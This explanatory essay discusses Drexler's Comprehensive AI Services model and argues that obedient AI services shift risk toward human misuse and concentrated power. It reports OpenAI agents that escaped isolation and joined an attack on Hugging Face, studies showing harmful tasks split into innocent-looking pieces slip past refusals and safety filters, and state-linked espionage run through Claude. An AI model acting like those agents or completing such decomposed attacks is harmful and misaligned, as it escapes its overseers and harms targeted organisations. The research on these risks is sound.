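# Misuse, concentrated power and structural risk in a world of superintelligent AI services

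## Superintelligent services and the people who direct them

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which superhuman ability takes the form of a large and growing set of services, each performing a limited task for someone, rather than a single machine with its own aims. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the model in documents he circulated between 2016 and 2018 and then published through the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. (The Center for AI Safety, which shares the initials, is a separate organisation.) He was responding to a scenario that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made familiar, in which an AI system improves itself until no one can stop it, then pursues a goal that its makers got wrong.

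If Drexler (2019) is right, people can have superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent. They could then use those abilities for bad purposes as well as good ones. *Reframing Superintelligence* judged the problem of what AI systems might choose to do relatively tractable, and pointed to "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". Crime, tyranny and arms races are all older than AI, and they can occur even when AI systems follow instructions.

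### Services, agents and automated research

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client. The client can be a person or another piece of software, so a broad service can call on narrower ones. In a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defined a service more tightly, as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Such a service can still be "superintelligent-level", which means only that the system beats the best humans at its task and implies nothing about its goals.

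"Agent" is harder to define. In a talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) acknowledged that nobody has a sharp definition and said he would use the word for a system best thought of as directed toward goals, one that plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense, and it is also a service, since it takes a passenger to a chosen address and is then finished. CAIS therefore includes many agents, but Drexler thinks people can do without agents whose goals have no end point, because a goal of unlimited scope gives a system reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and make itself smarter, whatever the goal is. Writers on AI risk call these convergent instrumental goals. A system with a fixed budget and a deadline would do its job worse if it pursued them.

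Drexler qualified this in the report's conclusions, writing that the same instrumental goals would come naturally to the human organisations that employ AI services. A ministry or a company does have an indefinite future to provide for, and it usually seeks more resources and resists abolition.

Drexler's standard example of ability without agency is translation. A system that translates chemistry textbooks does better if it knows chemistry, and one that translates novels does better if it has a good model of human motives, so developers have good reason to give such systems as much knowledge of the world as they can. Yet the system only turns one string of characters into another, and then its task ends. Drexler argued that if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, all its computation goes into translating. But he warned that similar understanding could create enormous risks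 in an autonomous corporation that maximised profit without constraint. He also left open how many other tasks are as self-contained as translation.

Drexler argues that a collection of bounded services could amount to general intelligence because it includes the service of developing new services. He reasons that if advances in AI allow people to automate any human task, piece by piece, they will also allow people to automate AI research and development, which consists of human tasks. Each gain then speeds up the search for the next. When he wrote, researchers were already using machine learning to design neural networks that outperformed hand-built ones.

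If a hospital wanted software to read a new kind of scan, development services would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, propose designs, train and test candidates, and monitor the chosen one in use. The resulting scan reader would not need to be able to build AI systems, and the services that built it would not need to change themselves. Improvement happens across a whole base of technology, much as better machine tools help to make better machine tools. In the talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the role of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), because with a service for making services, no task is permanently out of reach.

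Drexler expected this process to go very fast and thought that people could still guide it. Basic research on algorithms and training methods has no direct effect on the world, so people can watch it from outside without slowing it down. Developing applications requires more human involvement, because finding out what the client wants is part of the work. Drexler expected AI to take over large decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, and senior people to keep control of strategy. Those people would gain little by giving up the choice, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

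In the talk, Drexler illustrated this with a war. A commander asks for plans and states which trade-offs are acceptable between the effect on enemy forces, the number of civilian deaths and the reaction of international opinion. Planning services return several high-quality options within those limits, and the commander picks one. Drexler said he deliberately chose a case about projecting power because it was a hard one. The example shows that his model keeps a human in charge, but also how much then depends on that human. Drexler drew the same conclusion, saying he worried less about whether organisations would make aligned AI than about "whether the organizations themselves are aligned with general goals".

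### Misuse, accident and structure

People who study AI risk often sort it by what went wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from two common categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with a forged video to disrupt an election, automated phishing, or a drone used as a mobile bomb. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something that neither its developers nor its users wanted, counts as an accident in this scheme, however purposeful the system's behaviour may look.

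Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the categories of misuse and accident left out a great deal, because both direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act. Their example was Europe's railways before the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, the railways helped to bring the war about because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the trains contributed to a catastrophe even though they ran as their engineers intended and nobody was abusing them.

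To distinguish structural risk from misuse or accident, we can ask whether the danger would have remained if one person had behaved differently, for example if a criminal had had other motives or an engineer had been more careful. If the danger would have largely gone away, the case is misuse or accident. If it would have stayed about the same, someone else would presumably have set off the harm, and the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what started the slide.

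Real cases tend to fall into more than one category. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. By the usual definition this was an accident, but better engineering alone would not have dealt with its cause. It therefore seems more useful to ask how each of the three categories applies to an event than to assign the event to one of them.

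Power concentration, which overlaps with the other terms, means that a small group gains so much control over a state, an economy or the world that others can no longer check it. The group may do this on purpose, which is misuse on the largest scale, but it may also gain this control without a plan. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention that AI could lead to monopoly if its returns keep rising with the size of the firm, which would be a structural cause of a similar outcome. When an audience member asked Drexler in 2018 whether a state could take over the world with services alone, he answered "Maybe so" and called the attempt very risky.

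### An official and an opposition movement

Suppose an official wants to cripple an opposition movement before an election. He asks a planning service how to do it, and the service returns several options with estimates of cost and risk. He picks the option of turning the movement's two main factions against each other and then detaining the organisers in a single night.

The official gives an identification service phone records, donation lists and photographs from rallies, and gets back a ranked list of the movement's members. A writing service drafts messages for each of the movement's two factions, in the style its members trust, accusing the other of taking government money. A scheduling service assigns police units to addresses so that all the arrests happen within the same two hours, before members can warn each other. Each service completes a bounded task and stops. None has deceived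 the official, held on to resources or formed a view about who should win the election, and none wants anything. If alignment means that a system does what its client intends, all three services are aligned, even though together they have destroyed the movement.

Some of the features that make CAIS reassuring help little in this case. Drexler recommended giving each system only the information its task requires, partly because systems that know little about the general circumstances would find it hard to collude against their users. Here, that means the scheduling service receives only a list of addresses and times, which could equally be for deliveries. He also proposed that developers train models on the vast written record of people judging one another's actions, so that the models can predict what people would approve or disapprove of and be used to constrain other services, including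 "strategic advisory services to powerful actors". Such a model would very probably predict outrage at the official's plan. But it is a separate component, so somebody has to decide to include it and decide whose disapproval counts, and in this case that may well be the official or a contractor who works for him.

The example is a clear case of misuse because the harm would disappear if the official were replaced by someone who respects elections. Small changes to the example would introduce the other categories. If the identification service confused two people with the same name and the police arrested a bystander, the misuse would also involve an accident. In another version, the official has no particular hatred of the opposition, but three rival ministries are compiling their own lists, and any ministry without one will lose its budget and its minister. Dismissing the official would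 then change very little, because his successor would face the same pressure.

### What the argument takes for granted

All of this assumes that AI remains a set of services, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also expected pressure to remove the people who direct the services. Once a chief executive cannot improve on one system's advice or on the way another carries it out, a firm has no reason to keep the chief executive, and the two systems may be merged and given an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Shah expected that a single general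 agent, once anyone could build one, would outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

Part of the model has held up since then. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable independent agent. However, the leading AI products of 2026 do work as agents, and some have acted well outside their instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. It also reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, despite reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned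 tasks.

Drexler has never ruled out unsafe superintelligent agents. In his 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that someone will probably build unsafe agents unless others actively prevent it. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he wrote that, on his model, we should expect dangerous agents of superhuman ability to emerge fairly easily, and that there may be no way to avoid them. But he has consistently argued that people have another option. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as a resource, not an entity, and says people can steer it through structured workflows without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

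The question about misuse, power and competition is what danger would remain if services never became agents, which is the assumption most favourable to Drexler. Asking this does not require CAIS to be a good forecast. Shah drew the same boundary in a discussion of Drexler's report, reading Drexler as arguing only against accidents with general agents, not against malicious uses of AI. The danger would also remain if services did become agents, because a world with rogue agents would presumably still have obedient systems and people to give them orders.

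## What Drexler's report says about harm caused by people

Drexler conceded in 2019 that obedient services could do great harm in the wrong hands, but his remarks are scattered through a report of some 200 pages that is mostly about something else. This is partly because, as he explained in the preface, he wrote largely in response to discussions in the AI safety community about machines with their own goals. He also warned there that much of the text assumed familiarity with the concerns of around 2016 to 2018.

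Drexler's sentence in the preface about what humans might choose to do is therefore a weaker claim than it appears when quoted alone. He wrote that his work raised the question "implicitly", and added that advanced AI might be pivotal in solving the problems it creates. This is easy to picture when a machine misbehaves, because its owners can use other machines against it, but if the owners are the problem, someone else must have capable services too.

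### Familiar dangers, sooner

In his overview, Drexler argued that automated research could make AI improve surprisingly quickly, and that this makes several conventional risks more urgent. He named unpredictable failures, adversarial manipulation, criminal use, destabilising military applications and economic disruption. In his conclusions, he wrote that such risks are "apt to arrive more swiftly than expected, and perhaps in more acute forms".

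Drexler gave a clear reason for "more swiftly" but did not explain "more acute" in either passage. The most likely explanation is that institutions adapt at their own pace. If a new kind of fraud takes ten years to spread, banks can change their checks and courts can settle who bears the losses. The same fraud would do more damage if it spread in one year, even if each theft were no larger. Drexler's reassurance about agents also assumes fast, automated research, so readers who accept that reassurance have reason to accept this warning.

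Drexler thought the matter would be even more urgent if superintelligent systems could run on affordable hardware, and he saw substantial reason to think they could. He compared the share of a computer's capacity that a task uses with the share of a human brain that a similar task might occupy. His reference machine performs 10^15 operations a second. An image-recognition system working at roughly human speed needed about 10^10, or one part in 100,000 of the machine's capacity. If the equivalent work occupies one part in 1,000 of the brain, the machine has 100 times the brain's capacity. Several such comparisons gave ratios between 10 and 1,000. The brain fractions are guesses, as Drexler acknowledged, and raw capacity is no use without suitable software. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a shortage of computers would not keep finished services away from criminals for long. He expected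 competitive AI development, however, to need large-scale computing.

### The section on risks

In section 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler first says that services weaken the incentive to build dangerous agents and provide ways to manage them, then turns to the dangers.

Drexler's first concern was that people could use AI services to build the very agents he hoped to make unnecessary. Comprehensive services would include building autonomous systems that modify themselves, and he accepted that such a system could threaten humanity's existence. A client could also cause serious harm with a more ordinary aim. In a later section, Drexler imagined someone giving a system trained by trial and reward full access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Traders can profit by betting that a share price will fall, so the system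 might cause a fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. This case is partly misuse and partly accident, because the client wanted money but did not intend a blackout. Drexler explained how developers can keep control of an AI system by separating its parts, but he warned that having such means of control "precludes neither accidents nor abuse".

Drexler next discussed bad actors, in three sentences. He wrote that AI services are neutral in themselves and that people can already use them to do intentional harm. Better services could give such people more power, in ways both expected and not yet imagined, but "in compensation" they could also help others detect and resist bad actors. He ended by calling for the study of new policy options.

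"Neutral" is a fair description of translation, which serves a smuggler and a nurse equally well, but it fits some other services less well. Drexler's list of likely services, early in the report, includes computer hacking and military strategy as well as theorem proving and aircraft design. "In compensation" suggests that detection would offset the harm. Drexler gave no reason here to think that detection would keep up, though he later sketched a world with strong defences. Detection can also be a means of abuse. Drexler recommended research on ways to detect potential bad actors, and the official who used an identification service against an opposition movement would presumably have described its organisers that way.

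The third danger in section 14 can arise without a bad actor. Drexler wrote that "one person's service may be another person's threat", and he mentioned threats to business models, employment, privacy and military security. If a firm automates its accounts and dismisses its bookkeepers, the firm's interest in lower costs and the bookkeepers' interest in their jobs are both legitimate. Drexler therefore saw the problem as political, legal and economic, and he did not propose a technical remedy.

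Drexler was more pessimistic about seductive services, which harm people who welcome them. His examples were games that AI makes more addictive, online feeds that surround people with agreeable opinions, and messages tuned for appeal without regard to truth. He thought limiting the damage might raise intractable questions about values and policy. This is a serious problem for a model built on serving clients, because these clients ask for the services that harm them and keep using them.

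### Honest advice and its competitors

Drexler explained one source of seductive services in more detail when he discussed AI advisers. Suppose a service recommends an investment that would earn the client £100, and an honest description persuades her half the time. If developers score the service by what clients earn from its advice, the honest description scores £50 on average. A slanted description that persuades her 90% of the time scores £90 on average, so training the service on this score will produce slanted advice.

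His solution was to score advice by the result it would produce if the client followed it. Each description is then worth £100, because the score no longer depends on how likely she is to accept the advice, and manipulating her would not raise it. She can compare several options with honest estimates of their costs and risks, and choose for herself.

The solution only works if developers want to use it. Drexler pointed out that when developers compete and measure success by demand, the most popular adviser may be a harmful one, just as the news stories that attract most attention are often false. He expected AI to permit "radical scaling of deception in pursuit of profit and power", and thought it likely that "human-driven applications of these capabilities will be the leading concern" as the technology advanced. That is a much stronger statement than anything in his three sentences on bad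 actors. It also shows a limit of his technical solutions, because he knew how to build an adviser that had no incentive to deceive but expected that people would often deploy advisers that had one.

### Recklessness as a bad-actor risk

In section 28, Drexler considered an example from Nate Soares, who asked what might happen if people told a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. The instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody would need to hand over all of cancer research as one task. Separate systems could design experiments, model cells and compare proposals, while people supervised work that the law already requires them to supervise, such as clinical trials. He concluded that if such precautions take little effort, "unsafe development is best viewed as a bad-actor risk".

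This remark changes how one reads the preface. On Drexler's view, a laboratory that builds a dangerous agent when a safe alternative was available has created a human problem, even if the agent later does things that nobody at the laboratory wanted. The behaviour of AI systems looks tractable in his report partly because he has classed some of the worst cases as human problems.

Calling careless people "bad actors" makes some sense. If a builder ignores a cheap and well-known precaution and the building falls down, people rightly blame the builder. But careless and malicious people call for different remedies. Inspections and liability may work on a company that cuts corners, but not on a terrorist group, which will ignore both. The label can also hide the reasons for carelessness. Uber's engineers might count as bad actors by this standard because they switched off a working emergency brake,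 but replacing them would not have removed the pressure from competitors and a new chief executive. Drexler knew that such pressures existed, and he listed incentives to violate safety guidelines among the subjects that deserved research.

Drexler's argument also depends on his condition that safety "need not greatly impede development". If containing a powerful system is slow or expensive, or if nobody yet knows how to do it, even a conscientious laboratory could build something unsafe. For example, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 could be classed under bad actors or under accidents, depending on what precautions OpenAI could have taken and how much time and money they would have required.

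Drexler used the same category in section 33, where he discussed the old idea of keeping a superintelligent system in a "box", a sealed computer with people outside. He thought this unrealistic because many organisations would be developing AI at once, and the world outside would have more capability than any single system inside. Without a box, however, there is no single place to contain AI. He wrote that, without "systemic constraints", advanced AI will enable people to build systems that are "radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes". This is a stronger claim than in his passage on bad actors, where he wrote only that services "could" empower them.

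Drexler did not specify the constraints, but he did point out that people who can build many different systems have the advantage of being able to use some of them to check the others.

### Many systems and perhaps one owner

In section 34, Drexler argued that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. Independent groups could go on developing AI separately, as they did when he wrote, or one organisation could get far ahead of the others. He did not claim that having many systems check one another would also spread power widely.

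The second outcome could come about because a developer's own tools help it make better tools. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build its first generation of automated research tools, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. A rival follows the same path six months behind. After three years the leader has completed four generations and the rival three. Nine months later the leader has completed nine and the rival five, although the rival is still only six months behind. Progress cannot accelerate like this forever, and a rival who could buy or copy the leader's tools would catch up. Drexler therefore warned that if proprietary tools drove steeply accelerating progress, wide gaps could open between competitors and leave a leader with most of the strong capabilities.

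Drexler had argued in his discussion of boxes that no single AI system would contain most of the world's capability. Here he allowed that a single organisation might own most of the systems, which is compatible with that argument. The systems could still check one another for errors and collusion, but they would all do so for the same owner.

Drexler suggested that centralisation might make AI easier to control, while dividing complementary capabilities among several organisations might make them depend on one another and reveal more of what they were doing. For instance, if one company had the best training methods and another the best computers, neither could make much progress in secret. He did not say which arrangement was better or how to bring it about.

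In section 31, Drexler considers what a leader could do with a wide gap, and distinguishes "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". Bostrom used "superpower" for an ability in a strategically important field, such as hacking or economic production, that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so only one holder can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler introduced "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. If several large states all have services that find software flaws faster than any human team, they each have a supercapability but not a superpower.

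An AI system can be far more capable than any human and still be unable to overpower a world full of equally capable systems. This answers one common fear about superintelligence, but it is much less reassuring about people, mainly because, as Drexler accepted, automated research could open a large gap between the first and second contenders in a race to develop AI. He wrote that greatly superior abilities in production, technology, planning, hacking or social manipulation could then give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He regarded this outcome as path-dependent and "potentially subject to choice", but he did not say whose choice it would be, and a leader and its rivals would probably choose differently.

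Bostrom's threshold is also very high. Someone who wants to rule one country only has to be more capable than the people who could stop him, not more capable than the rest of the world combined. The official with his three services was far from having a superpower, and needed only services that his opponents lacked.

Sections 31 and 34 belong together, since Section 31 describes the advantage a gap would confer and Section 34 describes how a gap might open. Drexler's report has many cross-references, but none between these two sections.

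### How much space the subject gets

Drexler gave bad actors one short paragraph, which looks like neglect next to about eight pages comparing computers with brains and about four on whether AI systems that answer questions would collude against their users. It would be unfair to judge him by that paragraph alone, since his remarks on deception, reckless development and centralisation are all more substantial. He also had a reasonable excuse, because he was answering questions people had asked him about agents.

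The imbalance still matters because Drexler proposed specific measures against collusion, such as using diverse systems and setting critics to look for misleading answers, but against bad actors he mainly called for further study. Most of his safety measures assume that whoever runs the services wants them to be safe. When he predicted that safety researchers would be advising AI developers, he put "responsible" in brackets before "developers". Similarly, his argument that senior people will keep control of strategy does not address what they will do with it.

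### What Drexler said later

In his 2023 retrospective, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but that one general technology, large language models, had turned out to provide translation, conversation, medical answers and computer code. This affects how suppliers can prevent misuse, although he did not make that connection there. A supplier of separate services can decline to offer one for hacking, but a supplier whose model can write both ordinary and malicious software has to tell the requests apart.

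Drexler wrote that language models had made the risks in section 14 "more concrete and urgent", and that concerns about economic, political and military disruption applied "with full force". He noted that a model could propose plans for world conquest if someone prompted it to, and mentioned in passing that models might assist "power-seeking humans". He was more cautious about AI systems that manipulate their clients, writing that the scenarios he had discussed had not yet occurred.

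His forecast at the end was much plainer than the 2019 preface. He expected the greatest danger to come from "misaligned humans", people who are irresponsible, malicious or seeking power. Until then, "misaligned" had usually described machines. Including irresponsibility was consistent with his earlier view that reckless development is a human failing, and he now made the pursuit of power a category of its own. All three are faults in someone's conduct, so the list does not obviously cover the bookkeepers' employer or anyone else who does harm while behaving reasonably.

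In the retrospective, Drexler also skipped sections 26 to 37, which he described as outside its focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise. They include his discussions of reckless development, superpowers, boxes and centralisation. He called human beings the dominant threat in the same article, but left out the sections that deal most directly with how much power some people might acquire.

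He has since given more attention to what powerful people and states would want. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together twenty-seven articles, he argues that the prospect of abundance changes strategic incentives, that uncertainty creates pressure to cooperate, and that controlled disclosure can let rivals verify one another's actions. These arguments are more about relations between the people who direct AI than about how power is distributed in the first place. An automatically generated summary posted under *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent work, lists the future of economic concentration among the questions he leaves underexplored.

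## The argument that obedient services replace misalignment with misuse

A service has no aims of its own and works toward whatever its client wants. Critics of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) argue that Drexler's model therefore moves the danger from machines to people without reducing it. Suppose engineers succeed completely and no AI system ever wants anything. A man who wants to empty strangers' bank accounts can then use services that program, write and plan better than anyone he could have recruited, and they work as well for him as for a hospital. In the past he would have needed accomplices, some of whom would have refused or gone to the police.

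Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, state the argument more precisely, in terms that were written for general agents but also fit services well. The alignment target is the group of people whose goals a system is supposed to share. If the target leaves anyone out, the system's goals do not limit how badly those people may fare, and any member of the target can use the system against them. Misalignment is dangerous, but better alignment removes an obstacle to such misuse, because someone who cannot control a system cannot rely on it to carry out a scheme with many steps.

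They also distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match the operator's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the system's goals change when the operator changes his mind. Dynamic alignment makes more elaborate misuse possible. A service is about as dynamically aligned as a system can be, since it accepts a new aim with every request, from whoever holds the account.

Aligning services with everyone who has a moral claim to consideration could in principle avoid the misuse problem. But such a service would have to weigh each request against the interests of people the client never mentioned and sometimes refuse, so it would no longer do whatever bounded task a client requested.

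### What early critics found missing

In *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) thought Drexler was less worried about rogue services than about criminals, enemy militaries and addictive media, yet wrote little about them. Drexler seemed to hope that the usual processes would deal with these problems, or that well-meaning people would do so with superintelligent services of their own. Alexander joked that people might one day speak of needing a good guy with an AI to stop a bad guy with an AI, adapting a slogan used by American opponents of gun control.

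Even if attackers and defenders had equally good services, they might not benefit equally. Alexander reported a worry of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI will naturally be better at objective goals, such as maximising clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's users something of real value. A fraudster can judge his services by the money they bring in, while a regulator who wants companies to treat people fairly has no measure that simple. Defenders sometimes have a clear measure too, as when a bank judges its services by how much it loses to fraud. But when they are protecting something hard to measure, such as honest public debate, they may benefit less than attackers do.

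Much of Drexler's plan depends on relatively responsible organisations developing CAIS well before anyone else has equally powerful AI. Peter McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, found this plausible but called it "one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis". He would have been more confident if powerful AI required expensive hardware, because large institutions tend to avoid risk. But Drexler estimated that existing supercomputers already matched the brain's raw computing power, which suggested that many more groups might succeed. McCluskey was thinking mainly of a poorly funded company or a lone hacker who gambles on building an agent, but his point applies at least as well to a gang that only wants to use services for theft.

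McCluskey expected the senior people who had strategic planning services to restrict access to them, and he doubted that the public could do much harm with the remaining services. A self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover did not sound to him like a dangerous combination. In a comment, he admitted that he would like a better reason than having looked for risks for a few minutes and found none. He was about 50% confident that CAIS, with ordinary vigilance from developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

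Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, made a more fundamental objection in comments beneath Shah's summary of the report. He complained that Drexler had given what he calls "human safety problems" three short paragraphs out of hundreds of pages, although Drexler had told him that the problems he raised were critically important. Dai also preferred to ask how to design systems of people and AI together to minimize total risk, rather than what humans might choose to do with their capabilities. Drexler's wording takes human choices as given and asks what AI will add to them. Dai expected AI to make the choices themselves worse by default, partly by changing people's circumstances very fast, which implies that even a well-meaning client may misuse a service.

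Shah was more hopeful, suggesting that people could also develop services that judge how disruptive a new technology will be or point out a client's blind spots. Dai replied that there were few historical examples to train such a service on, and that a narrow one could easily miss what was new about a technology. He thought a system general enough to do the job well would arrive only after AI had created many of the dangers. By then, simpler services would be in circulation and hard to restrict. Shah agreed, and said he did not think anyone disputed that claim.

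This is a large concession, because a service that finds flaws in software is presumably easier to build than one that can judge whether a particular client should know about them. People may therefore have the first without the second for years.

Dai also questioned the period of "unopposed preparation" in which, according to Drexler, responsible people could use services to build defences before dangerous agents appeared. He asked why someone would not assemble the services into an agent, or hire services to design one, as soon as they could. Dai argued that if Drexler believed such an agent would be little more capable than the services themselves, he could simply have explained how police and armies would cope with human adversaries who used services. For readers worried about misuse, the lack of this explanation is the report's most important omission.

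### Services compared with agents

Whether misuse counts against services in particular depends on what people would build instead. If the official who uses services to break up an opposition movement had an obedient agent, he could give it one instruction rather than choose a plan and divide it among services. All the same misuse would be possible, and the agent might also pursue something he did not intend.

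The obedient agent has one advantage for everyone but the official. It needs access to most of the plan to carry it out, which gives a developer a basis for training it to refuse such requests and means a court could later examine the record in one place. Services spread the plan over several systems and perhaps several suppliers. The official has to do a little more work to coordinate them, though a good planning service would help with that too. In this example, services are not inherently worse than an obedient agent, but they can make misuse harder to recognise.

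An agent with good values would refuse to help someone who wanted to misuse it. But if its owner can change those values, an official with enough authority can order the change and, after some delay, have an obedient agent. If nobody can change them, the agent will keep refusing, but people will have lost the power to correct it when it misjudges a case or when its values turn out to be wrong.

Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, rejects this bargain. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wants AI systems to have good character, but he thinks that relying on it to stop people from seizing power is bound to fail. He would not want an AI system to decide on its own to leak classified documents, as Edward Snowden did. He also points out that a human employee can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news, while an AI system in a sensitive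 job may see almost nothing beyond its task and so be unable to tell what the task is for.

Barak's example is extreme. A system that declines to help leaves humans with much more control than one that acts against its owner. Commercial models already decline many requests, because developers train them to be harmless as well as helpful and honest. This training makes an otherwise obedient product slightly more like an agent with good values, which seems a sensible compromise. However, Barak's point about context applies to declining as much as to leaking, because a system can decline a harmful task only if it has enough information to recognise it.

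### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Developers usually test whether a model will do something harmful. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed why a good result can be misleading. Many harmful tasks combine difficult parts that are harmless on their own with easy parts that are harmful. Someone can have a leading model do the difficult parts without tricking it into breaking its rules, and have a weaker model that seldom refuses do the rest.

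In one experiment, the researchers used 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, succeeded at none of them, mostly because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose weights anyone could download, succeeded at about 3% at best, mostly because it was not capable enough. Together they succeeded at 43%, which was the largest gain. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, went from 24% alone to 50% in combination. The researchers generated the tasks artificially and another AI model marked the answers, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that combining models raised the success rate for every weak model tested.

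This result is a problem for CAIS because clients in a world of services routinely divide large tasks among specialised systems, just as the attacker does. Checking that each service is safe on its own would not show that the services are safe in combination.

The problem persists in more capable models. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records, in a simulated company with real software. They gave each task to seven AI agents, first whole and then divided into pieces that looked innocent. The agents received the pieces one at a time with no memory of earlier ones, as if each had come from a different account. Six of the seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks and fully completed at most 3%. When the tasks were divided, the same six refused at least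 one piece in only 6% to 17% of them and fully completed 43% to 68%.

When a task split into pieces failed, the agent had usually made a mistake with the software. Refusals explained at most a third of the failures. These mistakes offer little protection, because developers are working hard to eliminate them. Three separate safety filters, shown the pieces without their context, each judged about 97% of them harmless. The filters were working properly, because the pieces were harmless in the sense that an honest employee might have asked for any of them.

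The cleared memory in this experiment resembles Drexler's measure against collusion between AI systems, which was to tell each system only what its task requires. The same restriction keeps a system from noticing when one user's separate requests add up to something harmful. Designers may therefore have to choose between preventing collusion and detecting this kind of misuse, or else let a separate monitor see the requests together.

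### Operations that people have directed

Attackers have already carried out espionage by dividing the work into subtasks for an AI service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News (2025), and some of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers had broken the operation into phases and subtasks, as Kothamasu and colleagues note. Anthropic banned the accounts and added ways to detect such attacks.

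Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* covers security specialists' scepticism about this figure. But the exact share matters little to the argument about misuse. The purpose came entirely from people, and the smaller their share of the labour, the more operations the same number of spies can run.

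Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that Anthropic later caught a group using Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had broken into hotel Wi-Fi providers and diverted travellers to computers the hackers controlled. Martin noted that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects, so it is hard to know how unusual the case was.

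Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some concerned hacking, and others surveillance, political influence, fraud, conventional weapons or biology. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of attacks since January 2023 in which someone used AI or credibly may have done. AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The share in which AI did some of the attacking itself has risen quickly, from none of the 27 cases in 2024 to 13 of the 80 in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. The list leaves out attacks that nobody wrote up, and only about half of its entries have confirmed evidence that AI was involved. Some of the growth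 may also reflect greater interest in the subject, but it would be surprising if interest alone had raised the share from a sixth to almost a half between 2025 and 2026.

The tools in these cases were mostly general models and agents rather than the narrow services Drexler had in mind, so the cases are better evidence about obedient agents than about CAIS. They still support the premise, common to both, that an AI system with no hostile aims can do much of the work for someone who has them.

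### Barriers to outsiders

Suppliers have several ways to keep dangerous services from dangerous clients. They can train models to refuse, limit access to the most capable services, check who their customers are, and watch for harm that builds up over many requests.

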